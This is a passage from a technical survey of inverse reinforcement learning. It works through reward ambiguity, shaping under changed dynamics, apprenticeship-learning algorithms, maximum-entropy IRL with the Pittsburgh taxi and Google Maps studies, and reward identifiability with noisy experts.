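Komanduru and Honorio raise a different objection, which applies even without transfer. The learner in practice estimates the transition probabilities from data, and earlier work did not guarantee that the expert's policy would be optimal for the learned reward under the true probabilities. Komanduru and Honorio instead choose the smallest reward that favours the expert's action over every alternative by a margin of at least 1 in every state, which also rules out the zero reward. They prove that the number of samples this method needs grows roughly with the square of the number of states. No finite number of samples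 is enough in the borderline problems, where ties are unavoidable.

### How ambiguity defeats transfer

Ambiguity about the reward is harmless if every feasible reward leads to the same behaviour. Skalse and colleagues show that this is largely true in the expert's own environment, provided the learner knows all the optimal actions in each state and excludes rewards that make other actions equally good. Lazzati and Metelli stress that feasible rewards can have different optimal policies in a new environment.

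Take the true reward in the three-state example and shape it with Φ = V. The values are V(A) = 9, V(B) = 10 and V(C) = 0, so the shaped rewards under the original controls are:

- left in A: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0
- right in A: 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9
- either action in B: 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0
- either action in C: 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0

The learned reward is −9 for going right in A and 0 everywhere else. An agent that optimises it goes left, as the expert does. After the controls are swapped, the learned reward is still 0 for left and −9 for right. It gives B and C the same value of 0, so the agent goes left again, arrives in C and loses 9 under the true reward.

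This seems to contradict the theorem that shaping is safe under any dynamics. But the theorem concerns a term that depends on the next state. Stored by state and action, the term has the old law P built into it, just as the one-off payment for arriving in B did:

F_P(s, a) = γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

A table that keeps the next state, with 0 for moving from A to B and −9 for moving from A to C, gives the right answer after the swap:

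| Reward after the swap | Value of left | Value of right | Choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 9 | right | 0 |
| Shaped, stored by state and action | 0 | −9 | left | 9 |
| Shaped, stored with the next state | −9 | 0 | right | 0 |

The general error is easy to calculate. Under a new law P′, the stored reward equals a correctly shaped one plus

γ Σ [ P(s′ | s, a) − P′(s′ | s, a) ] Φ(s′)

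After the swap, this adds 9 to left in A and subtracts 9 from right, which reverses their order. The error is small if the dynamics barely change. If half a percent of the probability moves to different states, the error in this example is at most 0.9 × 0.005 × 10 = 0.045, and the maximum-error bound limits the regret to 0.9. The limit for a copied policy after a change of the same size is similar, at 0.86.

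With Φ = V, the shaped reward is zero for the expert's optimal actions and negative for all others. Under any new dynamics, an agent gets the highest possible total, zero, by repeating what the expert did in each state. This reward encodes the expert's policy and the penalty for departing from it, but no longer encodes why B is better than C, so a learner that recovered it would gain nothing over behavioural cloning.

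Demonstrations under the original controls can't distinguish this reward from the true one. A noisy expert's policy would provide more information, but *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) resolves the ambiguity only with a second discount factor or a sufficiently different environment.

Restricting the reward to states would exclude the shaped table, and any state reward with R(B) > R(C) would still lead the agent to B after the swap. But R(A) could still take any value. Suppose the learned reward is 2 in A, 1 in B and 0 in C, and the new controls allow the agent to stay in A. Under this reward, staying is worth 20 and going to B is worth 2 + 9 = 11, so the agent stays in A and again loses 9.

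Rewards that depend on the next state leave the most room for error, even on transitions that were possible under the old dynamics. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, a reward that fits the old environment perfectly can have any expected value in the new one. This holds even if the learner knows the exact action values Q for every state and action, which is far more than it could learn from an expert's behaviour.

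## 2004 to 2007: Matching the expert without recovering the reward

A learner that only has to do as well as the expert, in the expert's own environment, can do so without identifying which of the many feasible rewards is the true one. It needs a policy that would match the expert's value under any of them. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng called this task apprenticeship learning, gave two algorithms that find such a policy, and proved how many demonstrations are enough. Both algorithms produce a series of candidate rewards, but the guarantee holds even if none of them is the true reward.

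### Feature expectations

The method assumes that a designer can list what matters in a task, though not how much each item matters. Each state s has k features, numbers between 0 and 1 that form a vector φ(s). In driving, one feature might be 1 when the car is touching another car and 0 otherwise. The true reward is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights w*:

R(s) = w* · φ(s) = w*₁φ₁(s) + … + w*_kφ_k(s)

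The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so no reward is larger than 1 in size. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that an agent following it can expect:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's value is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, J(π) = w* · μ(π).

We can give the three-state example one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. A policy that goes left in A then has feature expectations (1, 9, 0), because it spends one step in A and a discounted total of 9 steps in B. Going right gives (1, 0, 9), and tossing a fair coin gives (1, 4.5, 4.5). The true weights are (0, 1, 0), so the three policies have values 9, 0 and 4.5, as before.

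Now suppose a learner finds a policy π̃ whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. For any weights w that the method allows,

| w · μ(π̃) − w · μ_E | ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖ ‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The left-hand inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the right-hand one holds because a vector of weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1 has length at most 1.

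The inequality holds for every allowed w, so the learner doesn't have to choose among rewards. It also holds when the expert isn't optimal, so a learner that matches a poor expert's feature expectations does about as poorly as the expert. The maximum-entropy methods that began in 2008 built on matching feature expectations.

### The max-margin and projection algorithms

A learner can't easily search for a policy with given feature expectations. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) explains that the feature expectations of all policies, including mixtures, fill a convex shape with flat sides, and each corner belongs to a policy that takes one fixed action in each state. With |𝒜| actions and |𝒮| states, there are |𝒜| to the power |𝒮| such policies, far too many to list. But an ordinary planning algorithm can find the shape's farthest point in any direction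 w, because that point belongs to the optimal policy for the reward w · φ. Abbeel and Ng's algorithms repeat this step in different directions.

The max-margin algorithm has four steps:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Find the optimal policy for the reward w · φ, compute its feature expectations, add it to the list and return to step 2.

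Step 2 is a small IRL problem, similar to Ng and Russell's method for recorded trajectories. It is a quadratic program rather than a linear one because it limits the length of w. A support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap, solves the same problem. Here, one group contains only the expert's feature expectations, and the other contains those of the learner's policies.

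When the algorithm stops, the list contains, for every allowed reward, at least one policy that comes within ε of the expert. Different rewards may need different policies, so someone still has to choose one. The designer can do this by testing the policies, and a standard theorem on convex sets reduces the number to test to at most k + 1.

The learner can also mix the policies on the list. At the start of each run it draws one policy, with fixed probabilities λ₁, …, λ_n, and follows it to the end. The mixture's feature expectations are the average of the individual policies' feature expectations, weighted by these probabilities. Another quadratic program finds the probabilities that bring this average closest to μ_E, leaving a distance of at most ε.

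A mixture can match the expert's averages without resembling the expert on any one occasion. If a driver divides the discounted time on each trip equally between two lanes, a learner that spends half its trips entirely in one lane and half entirely in the other has the same lane averages. Zahavy and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Syed, Bowling and Schapire that converts any mixture into a single policy with the same feature expectations. It uses the visiting frequencies d_j of the policies in the mixture:

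π(a | s) = Σ_j λ_j d_j(s, a) / Σ_j λ_j Σ_b d_j(s, b)

The projection algorithm replaces the quadratic program in step 2 with simple arithmetic. It keeps a running average μ̄ of the feature expectations found so far and sets

w = μ_E − μ̄

A feature gets a positive weight if the learner collects too little of it and a negative weight if it collects too much. The learner finds the optimal policy for w · φ, draws a line from μ̄ to that policy's feature expectations, and moves μ̄ to the point on the line closest to μ_E. It stops when the distance from μ̄ to μ_E is at most ε. Zahavy and colleagues recognised this algorithm as a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, a 1956 procedure for minimising a convex function by solving a series of linear problems.

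### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng's first theorem limits the number of rounds. If the learner knows μ_E exactly, both algorithms stop after at most

n = O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

rounds, where O( ) means "at most a constant times".

To see why, let d be the current distance from μ̄ to μ_E. The new policy is optimal for the weights μ_E − μ̄, so it scores at least as well on them as the expert does. Its feature expectations therefore lie at least as far from μ̄ as μ_E does, measured in the direction of μ_E, and the line from μ̄ to them passes closer to μ_E than μ̄ is. Each feature total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so no two points are more than √k/(1 − γ) apart. This limits the angle between the line and the direction of μ_E, so the squared distance shrinks by at least the fraction (1 − γ)²d²/k in every round.

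With k = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, that fraction is at least 1/1,000 as long as d is above ε. The squared distance starts at 1,000 at most, so the learner needs at most about 6,900 rounds to reduce it to 1. This count assumes that every round is as slow as the final one. Using the actual d in each round removes the logarithmic factor and lowers the limit to 1,000 rounds. Zahavy and colleagues obtain the same improvement from the known analysis of the Frank–Wolfe method. They also add steps that reduce the weight on policies that later rounds have made unnecessary, so that for a given problem the number of rounds grows only in proportion to log(1/ε).

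The second theorem deals with the fact that a learner has to estimate μ_E from recorded trajectories. For the returned policy to come within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ, under any allowed reward, it is enough to record

m ≥ ( 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² ) × ln(2k/δ)

trajectories. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of m independent measurements is likely to stray from its true mean. With this many trajectories, every one of the k estimates is probably within ε/(2√k) of the truth, so the whole vector is within ε/2. The learner then runs the algorithm until it comes within ε/2 of the estimate, and the two errors add up to at most ε.

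For k = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives

2,000 × ln 400 ≈ 12,000 trajectories

for a loss of up to 1 out of a possible 10. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger environment needs no more demonstrations if the features stay the same. But the horizon matters a great deal. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the requirement rises to about 1.2 million. The trajectories need not be long. When γ = 0.9, everything after step 44 contributes less than 0.1 to any feature total, so a learner can cut them off there at little cost.

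### The grid and driving experiments

Abbeel and Ng needed far fewer demonstrations in practice. Their first test used a grid of 128 × 128 squares in which 30% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 blocks of 16 × 16 squares and gave each block one feature. Each block had a 10% chance of carrying a reward of random size. The discount factor was 0.99, and the agent started in a random square.

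With the exact μ_E, both algorithms approached the expert's feature expectations within 30 rounds, and the projection version was slightly faster. Abbeel and Ng then varied the number of recorded trajectories and compared their method with three ways of copying actions. One was the "mimic the expert" clone. The other two used a single rule throughout each block, either choosing actions as often as the expert did there or always choosing the expert's most common action there.

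The apprentice needed only a few trajectories to come close to the expert, far fewer than the clone needed. The theorem would require about 100,000 trajectories to guarantee a loss of at most 10 out of a possible 100. The one-rule-per-block policies beat the clone when data were scarce but never reached the expert's level, because the best behaviour varies within a block. Telling the algorithm which blocks had non-zero rewards further reduced the number of trajectories it needed.

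This is good evidence for generalisation in the sense of the first section. A few trajectories cover a small part of a grid with 16,384 squares, and the clone moves at random in the rest. But the comparison favoured the apprentice, which knew the transition law and whose rewards had only 64 unknown numbers. Abbeel and Ng also scored it by the best policy on its list, and picking out that policy requires the true reward. They tested every method under the same dynamics as the expert, so the experiment provides no evidence about transfer.

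The second test used a driving simulator. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and could steer to any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Five features recorded its lane or roadside position, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and the researchers picked a policy from the list by inspection. The learned cars reproduced each style, as judged by eye. Some of the published measurements, as shares of driving time, are:

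| Style | Feature | Driver | Learned policy | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | Collision | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.077 |
| | Right lane | 0.598 | 0.604 | 0.032 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | Collision | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.234 |
| | Middle lane | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.049 |
| Right lane nasty: stay off the road, return to hit cars | Collision | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.108 |
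| | Off-road right | 0.706 | 0.733 | 0.056 |
| | Right lane | 0.291 | 0.267 | 0.059 |
| Middle lane: ignore other cars | Collision | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.009 |
| | Middle lane | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.813 |

The match is rough in places, such as the nasty driver's middle lane. The weights mostly agree with what each driver was trying to do. Two drivers each spent 6% of their time in collisions, but the one who sought them out produced a collision weight of 0.108, while the one who merely ignored other cars produced 0.009. However, the driver who lurked off the road produced a slightly higher weight for the right lane than for the roadside. Abbeel and Ng note that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

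### The learned weights in the three-state example

Suppose the expert goes left in A and the algorithm starts with the policy "always right". The expert's feature expectations are (1, 9, 0) and the learner's are (1, 0, 9), so the projection algorithm sets

w = (1, 9, 0) − (1, 0, 9) = (0, 9, −9)

The max-margin algorithm chooses the same direction. The optimal policy for this reward goes left, which matches the expert exactly, so the algorithm stops. The final weights are proportional to 1 on B and −1 on C, like the reward from Ng and Russell's linear program, whereas the true weights are 1 on B and 0 on C.

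The policy is perfect, and the learned reward also survives the swapped controls, because it still favours B. But the penalty on C again makes the agent too cautious. Suppose a new environment offers the agent in A a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to B with probability 0.4 and otherwise to C. Staying is worth 0 under both rewards. The gamble is worth

0.9 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.6 under the true reward

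0.9 × (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10) = −1.8 under the learned reward

The agent stays in A and gives up 3.6. It would refuse any gamble with less than a 50% chance of reaching B, even though every such gamble is worth taking under the true reward. The learned reward is off by 1 in C, so the maximum-error bound is 20, which is too loose to rule out this loss.

More demonstrations wouldn't help, because the weights in the projection algorithm are always a difference between feature expectations that agents can achieve in the expert's environment. Every policy there spends one step in A and a discounted total of 9 in B and C together, so all such differences are multiples of (0, 1, −1). The true weights split into two parts:

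(0, 1, 0) = ½(0, 1, −1) + ½(0, 1, 1)

The second part adds the same 4.5 to the value of every policy, so it doesn't change how they compare. When the agent can stay in A, the second part starts to matter. Villin and colleagues narrow this gap for linear rewards by having the expert demonstrate under several dynamics.

If the expert is poor, the learned weights can favour the wrong state. Suppose the expert tosses a coin in A, which gives feature expectations of (1, 4.5, 4.5). If the algorithm starts with "always right", it sets w = (0, 4.5, −4.5), which rewards B. If it starts with "always left", it sets w = (0, −4.5, 4.5), which rewards C. In both cases the next policy is the opposite of the starting one. An equal mixture of the two matches the expert exactly, so the algorithm stops. Both runs return a policy worth 4.5, as the theorem guarantees, but a learner that used the second reward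 in a new environment would head for C.

Abbeel and Ng's theorem therefore guarantees performance in the demonstration environment, for any reward in the class. It doesn't guarantee an accurate reward, so it gives no ε for the transfer bound. Even in the same environment, it covers only the expert's starting distribution. If an agent could move from C to B, a learner that always starts in A could match the expert's feature expectations exactly even if its policy in C was to stay there forever.

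### Missing features and features on the wrong scale

If the true reward contains a remainder e(s) that the features can't express, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee loosens by O(max |e(s)|). The constant follows from the argument behind the maximum-error bound. The remainder can change each policy's value by at most max |e(s)|/(1 − γ), so it can change the difference in value between the apprentice and the expert by at most twice that. When γ = 0.9, a remainder of up to 0.05 per state can change that difference by up to 1.

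Neu and Szepesvári, in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012, first published in 2007), object that the guarantee also depends on the scale of the features. They show that a policy can come within ε of the expert's feature expectations and still have a value far below the expert's in relative terms.

Suppose a driver's true reward is −100 for each step in a collision and +1 for each step in the right lane. To satisfy the limit on the weights, the learner must divide both numbers by 101. With γ = 0.9, an expert who never collides and always keeps right then has a value of about 0.1. If the theorem guarantees a loss of at most ε = 1, the learner could lose ten times the expert's value. Reducing ε to 0.01 would make the guarantee useful but would require 10,000 times as many demonstrations. The theorem still holds, but it gives little assurance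 about small preferences when one rare event dominates the reward.

Neu and Szepesvári's alternative adjusts the reward weights until the resulting policy takes the same actions as the expert. They tested it on 10 × 10 grids with five features and ten recorded trajectories of 100 steps, measuring the squared difference between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities. One version of their method uses natural gradients, which measure the size of each adjustment by how much it changes the policy. Its average error was 0.005, against 0.047 for the max-margin algorithm. The errors were 0 and 0.070, respectively, when they replaced the features with random combinations of them, and 0.016 and 0.247 when they added noise of up to half of each feature's maximum.

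Those figures show that the max-margin algorithm is sensitive to the choice of features. But they exaggerate the difference in performance, because they use the measure that Neu and Szepesvári's method minimises. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm instead tries to match the expert's value, and may do so with actions that differ from the expert's.

### Apprenticeship learning as mimicry

A policy that matches the expert's feature expectations can't do much better than the expert either. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an Arbital essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, concludes that the method directly imitates the expert, even though it uses reinforcement learning to do so. In Christiano's reading, the "reward" in each round is a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the learner's earlier policies, and the planning step looks for a policy that the classifier labels as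 the expert. The resulting policy will never exceed the expert's performance, and it reproduces every quirk that a linear function of the features can measure.

The coin-tossing expert confirms this for the mixed policy, which copies the coin toss, but it isn't true of every policy on the list. A designer choosing from the list by hand could pick "always left" and earn 9 instead of 4.5.

Christiano also describes a failure that the theorems exclude by assuming a good planner. In a video game, a human player sometimes collects a star, which the learning agent can't do. The classifier may then learn the rule that whoever collects a star is human. An agent trained on this rule keeps trying for stars and may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score another way.

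Christiano's remedy is for the human to look at the classifier and stop collecting stars. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* develops this into a general procedure in which the demonstrator still completes the task but tries to use a method the machine can copy. This works only if there is a method both can use. If the human can only walk and the machine can only crawl, the machine can't learn to move by imitating the human, although both can move.

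The essay relates the procedure to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces examples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, credit Ho and Ermon with connecting the two for apprenticeship learning in 2016. Ho and Ermon's version allows rewards that aren't linear in the features, but this makes the optimisation problem non-convex, which limits what can be proved about it.

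### Syed and Schapire's game

In 2007 Syed and Schapire found a way to outperform a poor expert in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. They assume the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad and reverses the sign of the bad ones, so that more of every feature is better and no true weight is negative. They also assume that the true weights add up to 1 and that the features can range from −1 to 1.

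They treat learning as a game between the apprentice, who picks a mixed policy ψ, and an opponent, who picks the weights that make the apprentice look worst compared with the expert. The value of the game is

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [ w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E ]

By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v* stays the same if the opponent moves first. The apprentice can then respond with the optimal policy for the chosen weights, which is at least as good as the expert's, so v* is never negative.

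Their algorithm, MWAL, starts with equal weights on all features. In each round it finds the optimal policy for the current weights and compares that policy's feature expectations with the expert's. It then multiplies each weight by a factor, which is smaller the further the policy is ahead of the expert on that feature, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Features on which the apprentice lags gain weight, so later policies collect more of them. After T rounds the algorithm returns an equal mixture of all the policies it found. With enough rounds and demonstrations,

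J(ψ) ≥ J(π_E) + v* − ε

with high probability. This bound has no upper limit, unlike Abbeel and Ng's inequality.

The apprentice beats the expert if some mixed policy has a higher expectation for every feature. For the coin-tossing expert, let the features be presence in B and the negative of presence in C. The expert's feature expectations are (4.5, −4.5), and those of "always left" are (9, 0). The gain is 4.5 on both features, so it is the same whatever weights the opponent picks. Therefore v* = 4.5, and the apprentice earns 9. If the expert is optimal for the true reward, no policy can do better and v* is zero.

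The improvement comes from the designer's knowledge of the signs. A designer who is unsure of a feature's sign can include the feature twice, once with each sign. Syed and Schapire show that doing this for every feature forces v* to zero, and the apprentice goes back to mimicking the expert. A wrong sign is worse than an omitted one, because the apprentice may then depart from a good expert in the wrong direction.

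Their requirements also grow much more slowly with the number of features. For ε = 1, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, with exact planning and no other sources of error, the sufficient numbers are roughly:

| | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds, projection algorithm | 4,000 | 400,000 |
| Rounds, MWAL | 9,300 | 28,000 |
| Demonstrations, Abbeel and Ng | 12,000 | 2,100,000 |
| Demonstrations, Syed and Schapire | 10,800 | 19,000 |

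The figures for the projection algorithm omit the logarithm and allow for an estimated μ_E. MWAL needs fewer demonstrations because its weights add up to 1, so an error of ε on every feature changes the value by at most ε. Abbeel and Ng's proof bounds the length of the whole error vector, so it requires each feature to be √k times more accurate. Syed and Schapire believe that their analysis of the demonstrations also applies to the projection algorithm. If so, MWAL's only advantage would be that it takes fewer rounds.

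Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with the projection algorithm in a three-lane driving game with features for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and going fast. One expert drove at top speed and had 1.1 collisions per second. The projection algorithm copied this exactly, while MWAL kept the speed but had only 0.5 collisions per second. A second expert drove slowly, hit 2.23 cars per second and kept leaving the road. The projection algorithm copied that too, but MWAL drove at medium speed without colliding or leaving the road.

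MWAL achieved the same result without demonstrations. Syed and Schapire set μ_E to zero, so the apprentice looked for the policy with the best worst case over all weights. The bad expert's driving therefore had no visible effect on the result, which came from the signs of the features.

Syed and Schapire also sketch a version of their algorithm for unknown dynamics. The learner uses the demonstrations to estimate transition probabilities for state-action pairs that the expert visits often, and treats every other pair as leading to a dead end. With enough demonstrations, this adds only a small error to the guarantee. But the dead ends steer the learner away from states that the expert rarely visited, where a learned reward would have been most useful.

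Junca and Leiva let the designer supply a guess at the whole reward rather than just the signs. Their learner looks for a reward close to the guess and a policy that is optimal for that reward and does at least as well as the expert under it. Without the preference for the guess, the problem reduces to the earlier apprenticeship formulation. In the three-state example, rewards of 0 and −1 in C both explain an expert who goes left, so the learner can keep either guess, and the designer's choice alone determines whether the agent later accepts the gamble.

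## From 2008: What a noisy expert reveals

Many different policies can match the same feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithms return whichever match they reach first. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gave a rule for choosing among them, which leads to a model of an expert who usually acts well but sometimes makes mistakes. The frequency of those mistakes gives information about the reward that a perfect expert's behaviour would not.

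### Maximum entropy over paths

The principle of maximum entropy, which Jaynes put forward in 1957, applies when several probability distributions fit the known facts. It selects the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P log P, which is the distribution that commits to the least beyond those facts. Ziebart and colleagues apply it to whole paths. Write φ(ζ) for the total of each feature along a path ζ, and μ_E for the expert's average totals. The learner maximises

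−Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) φ(ζ) = μ_E

If the environment has no randomness, the method of Lagrange multipliers gives the solution

P(ζ) = exp(w · φ(ζ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · φ(ζ)) over all paths. There is one multiplier in w for each feature, and the multipliers act as reward weights. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. A poor path has a low probability instead of zero, so one wrong turn in the data doesn't rule out a reward.

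To find the weights, the learner makes the recorded paths as probable as possible. Their average log probability is w · μ_E − log Z(w), and its gradient is

μ_E − Σ P(ζ) φ(ζ)

The gradient is the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's. The projection algorithm used a similar difference as the weights themselves, but here it gives the direction of a small adjustment to them. Any local maximum of the function is also a global maximum, so repeated adjustments lead to the best weights. The gradient is zero at those weights, so the feature expectations match and Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies.

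There are too many paths to list, so the algorithm makes two passes over the states. The backward pass computes the sum of exp(reward) over all paths from each state, and an action's probability is its share of that sum. The forward pass uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state.

Some earlier methods, including Neu and Szepesvári's, made each action's probability depend on the value of the best route that follows it. Ziebart and colleagues show how this can distort predictions. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first road. These methods give the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. The percentages may change on the way back because the routes may branch differently in that direction. The maximum-entropy model gives each route one third in both directions.

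### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They modelled the road network as a deterministic MDP with over 300,000 states (road segments) and 900,000 actions (possible moves at junctions). They used 22 features to describe each segment's road type, speed, number of lanes and turns.

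Every destination defines a slightly different MDP, because the trip ends there at no further cost. The researchers assumed that drivers weigh the features in the same way wherever they are going, so they could learn one set of weights from all the trips. After discarding short, circular and noisy trips, they trained on 20% of the rest and tested on the other 7,403. Each model received the origin and destination of a test trip and predicted the route:

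| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Action-based model | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Lowest-cost route, action-based weights | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model did best on all three measures. Based on the difference in log probability, it typically gave the driver's actual route about 2.9 times the probability that the action-based model did. In matching routes, it beat the action-based weights by only one or two percentage points.

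Fewer than 2,000 training trips were enough to predict thousands of others, which is good evidence of generalisation. Ziebart and colleagues point out that a model that learns drivers' turns directly needs separate data for each destination and set of conditions, such as road closures. They also expected their weights to work in cities the drivers had never visited, but the test trips were by the same drivers on the same roads.

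Since the model gives probabilities for whole routes, it can also infer where a driver is going. It compares how well the route so far fits each possible destination and weights each one by how common it is. A companion paper on the same data, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), uses this approach to predict destinations and also predicts a driver's next turn.

### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), by Matt Barnes and colleagues, applied the same idea to a road network with 200 million states. The data came from two weeks of trips by people using Google Maps navigation. The researchers trained on 110 million routes and validated on 10 million routes from different dates.

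A table of rewards needs one entry for each move, while a table of policies needs one for each combination of move and destination. Google can therefore calculate the reward of every road segment in advance and run a fast search for the best route when someone asks for directions.

The learned reward predicted the exact route in 49.6% of car trips worldwide. The baseline, which used travel times and hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns, predicted 42.8%, so the relative improvement was 15.9%. For mopeds and scooters, tested in a smaller set of cities, it was 24.1%. The choice of IRL algorithm mattered little. The best one, which treated drivers as noisy for the next ten steps and as perfect planners after that, beat the next-best by only 0.4% for cars.

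The form of the reward mattered much more. In nine test cities, the baseline predicted 42.7% of car trips. A neural network that calculated rewards from road features raised this to 46.3%, and adding a separate adjustable reward for every road segment raised it to 50.3%. More than half of the improvement came from the rewards for individual segments, which provide no information about roads outside the training data.

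Those rewards can also compensate for mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a route as private because it had a gate, although the gate never closed. The model learned a large bonus for the gated segment, which cancelled the mistaken penalty. The reward predicted trips well, but part of it reflected an error in the data rather than a preference. If Google corrected the map, the bonus would make the road look better than it is.

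Barnes and colleagues also tested rewards from one region in others and found that accuracy fell. They attribute this to local preferences, though rewards for individual roads would also be less useful elsewhere. The drivers were also using a navigation app, so some were probably following its suggested routes. The study is strong evidence that a learned reward generalises to new trips on a familiar network, but its evidence on transfer is weaker and mostly unfavourable.

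### Experts in random environments

Roads are close to deterministic, but many environments aren't. In those environments, the entropy of a path comes from both the agent's choices and the environment, as *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. Maximising the total therefore favours randomness from either source. According to the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), this can produce policies that steer the agent towards states simply because they are unpredictable.

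The 2008 paper used an approximation for random environments, which assumes that chance has little effect on behaviour. This can make the expert look far too optimistic. Suppose that going left leads to a future reward of 5, while going right leads to 10 or 0 with equal probability. Both actions give 5 on average, but the approximation averages the exponentials of the rewards, so it gives right a score of log(½e¹⁰ + ½e⁰) ≈ 9.3, against 5 for left. It then predicts that the expert goes right 99% of the time, as if the expert could choose which reward follows.

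Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, solved this problem by maximising only the randomness of each choice, given what the agent knows at that moment. Their model averages over chance outcomes before exponentiating, so it predicts an even split in this example. The two versions are identical when the dynamics are deterministic (*Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2019), so the correction doesn't affect the taxi results.

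Most later theory uses this causal version, usually with a discount factor and a number η that sets how careful the expert is. The noisy expert maximises the usual discounted reward plus a bonus of 1/η times the entropy of each choice. The optimal policy satisfies

- Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)
- V(s) = (1/η) log Σ exp(ηQ(s, a)), summed over the actions
- π(a | s) = exp(η[Q(s, a) − V(s)])

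This is the ordinary Bellman equation with a smooth version of the maximum. The expert is almost perfect when η is large and chooses almost at random when η is near zero.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also proved that their model has the smallest worst-case error in predicting actions, measured by log probability, among all models that know the dynamics and the expert's feature expectations. They tested it on a simulated helicopter, using five imperfect demonstrations of hovering. The best controller for the learned reward performed at least as well as the demonstrations, while a controller from maximum-margin planning did poorly. Both the theorem and the experiment concern the dynamics under which the expert acted.

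### Reading the reward from the policy

Taking the logarithm of the noisy expert's policy and substituting the formula for Q gives

R(s, a) = (1/η) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

A learner that knows the policy, the dynamics and η can calculate the first term, but it doesn't know V, which depends on the reward it is looking for. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that for any function V, the formula gives exactly one reward that has V as its value function and produces the observed policy, so the policy provides no information about V.

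To check this, we can pick any V and define R by the formula. Then R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) equals (1/η) log π(a | s) + V(s). If we multiply this by η, take exponentials and add over the actions, we get exp(ηV(s)), because the probabilities add up to 1. So V satisfies the smooth Bellman equation, which has only one solution when γ is less than 1.

The terms that contain V are potential shaping with Φ = −V, averaged over the next state, so the reward is identifiable exactly up to potential shaping. The noisy expert's action probabilities determine the penalties that a perfect expert's policy did not. Each penalty is −(1/η) log π(a | s), so only one free number per state remains. Cao and colleagues confirm this by noting that, with n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries and the policy gives n(k − 1) independent numbers.

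In the three-state example with η = 0.2, left is better than right by 9, so the expert goes left with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2 × 9)) ≈ 86%. The learner can reverse the calculation if it knows that rewards depend only on the state:

- The log of the odds, 0.858 to 0.142, is 1.8.
- Dividing by η gives a difference of 9 in Q.
- That difference is 0.9 × 10 × [R(B) − R(C)], so R(B) − R(C) = 1.

The entropy bonuses in B and C are equal, so they cancel. A perfect expert would have revealed only that R(B) is at least R(C). A learner that knows the size of the gap can predict the expert's behaviour under new odds. For example, if left leads to B with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.3, the expert should go left about 71% of the time. The inferred gap depends on η, and a learner that assumed η = 0.4 would infer a gap half as large.

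R(A) is still unknown, as it was with a perfect expert, and so is the overall level of R(B) and R(C).

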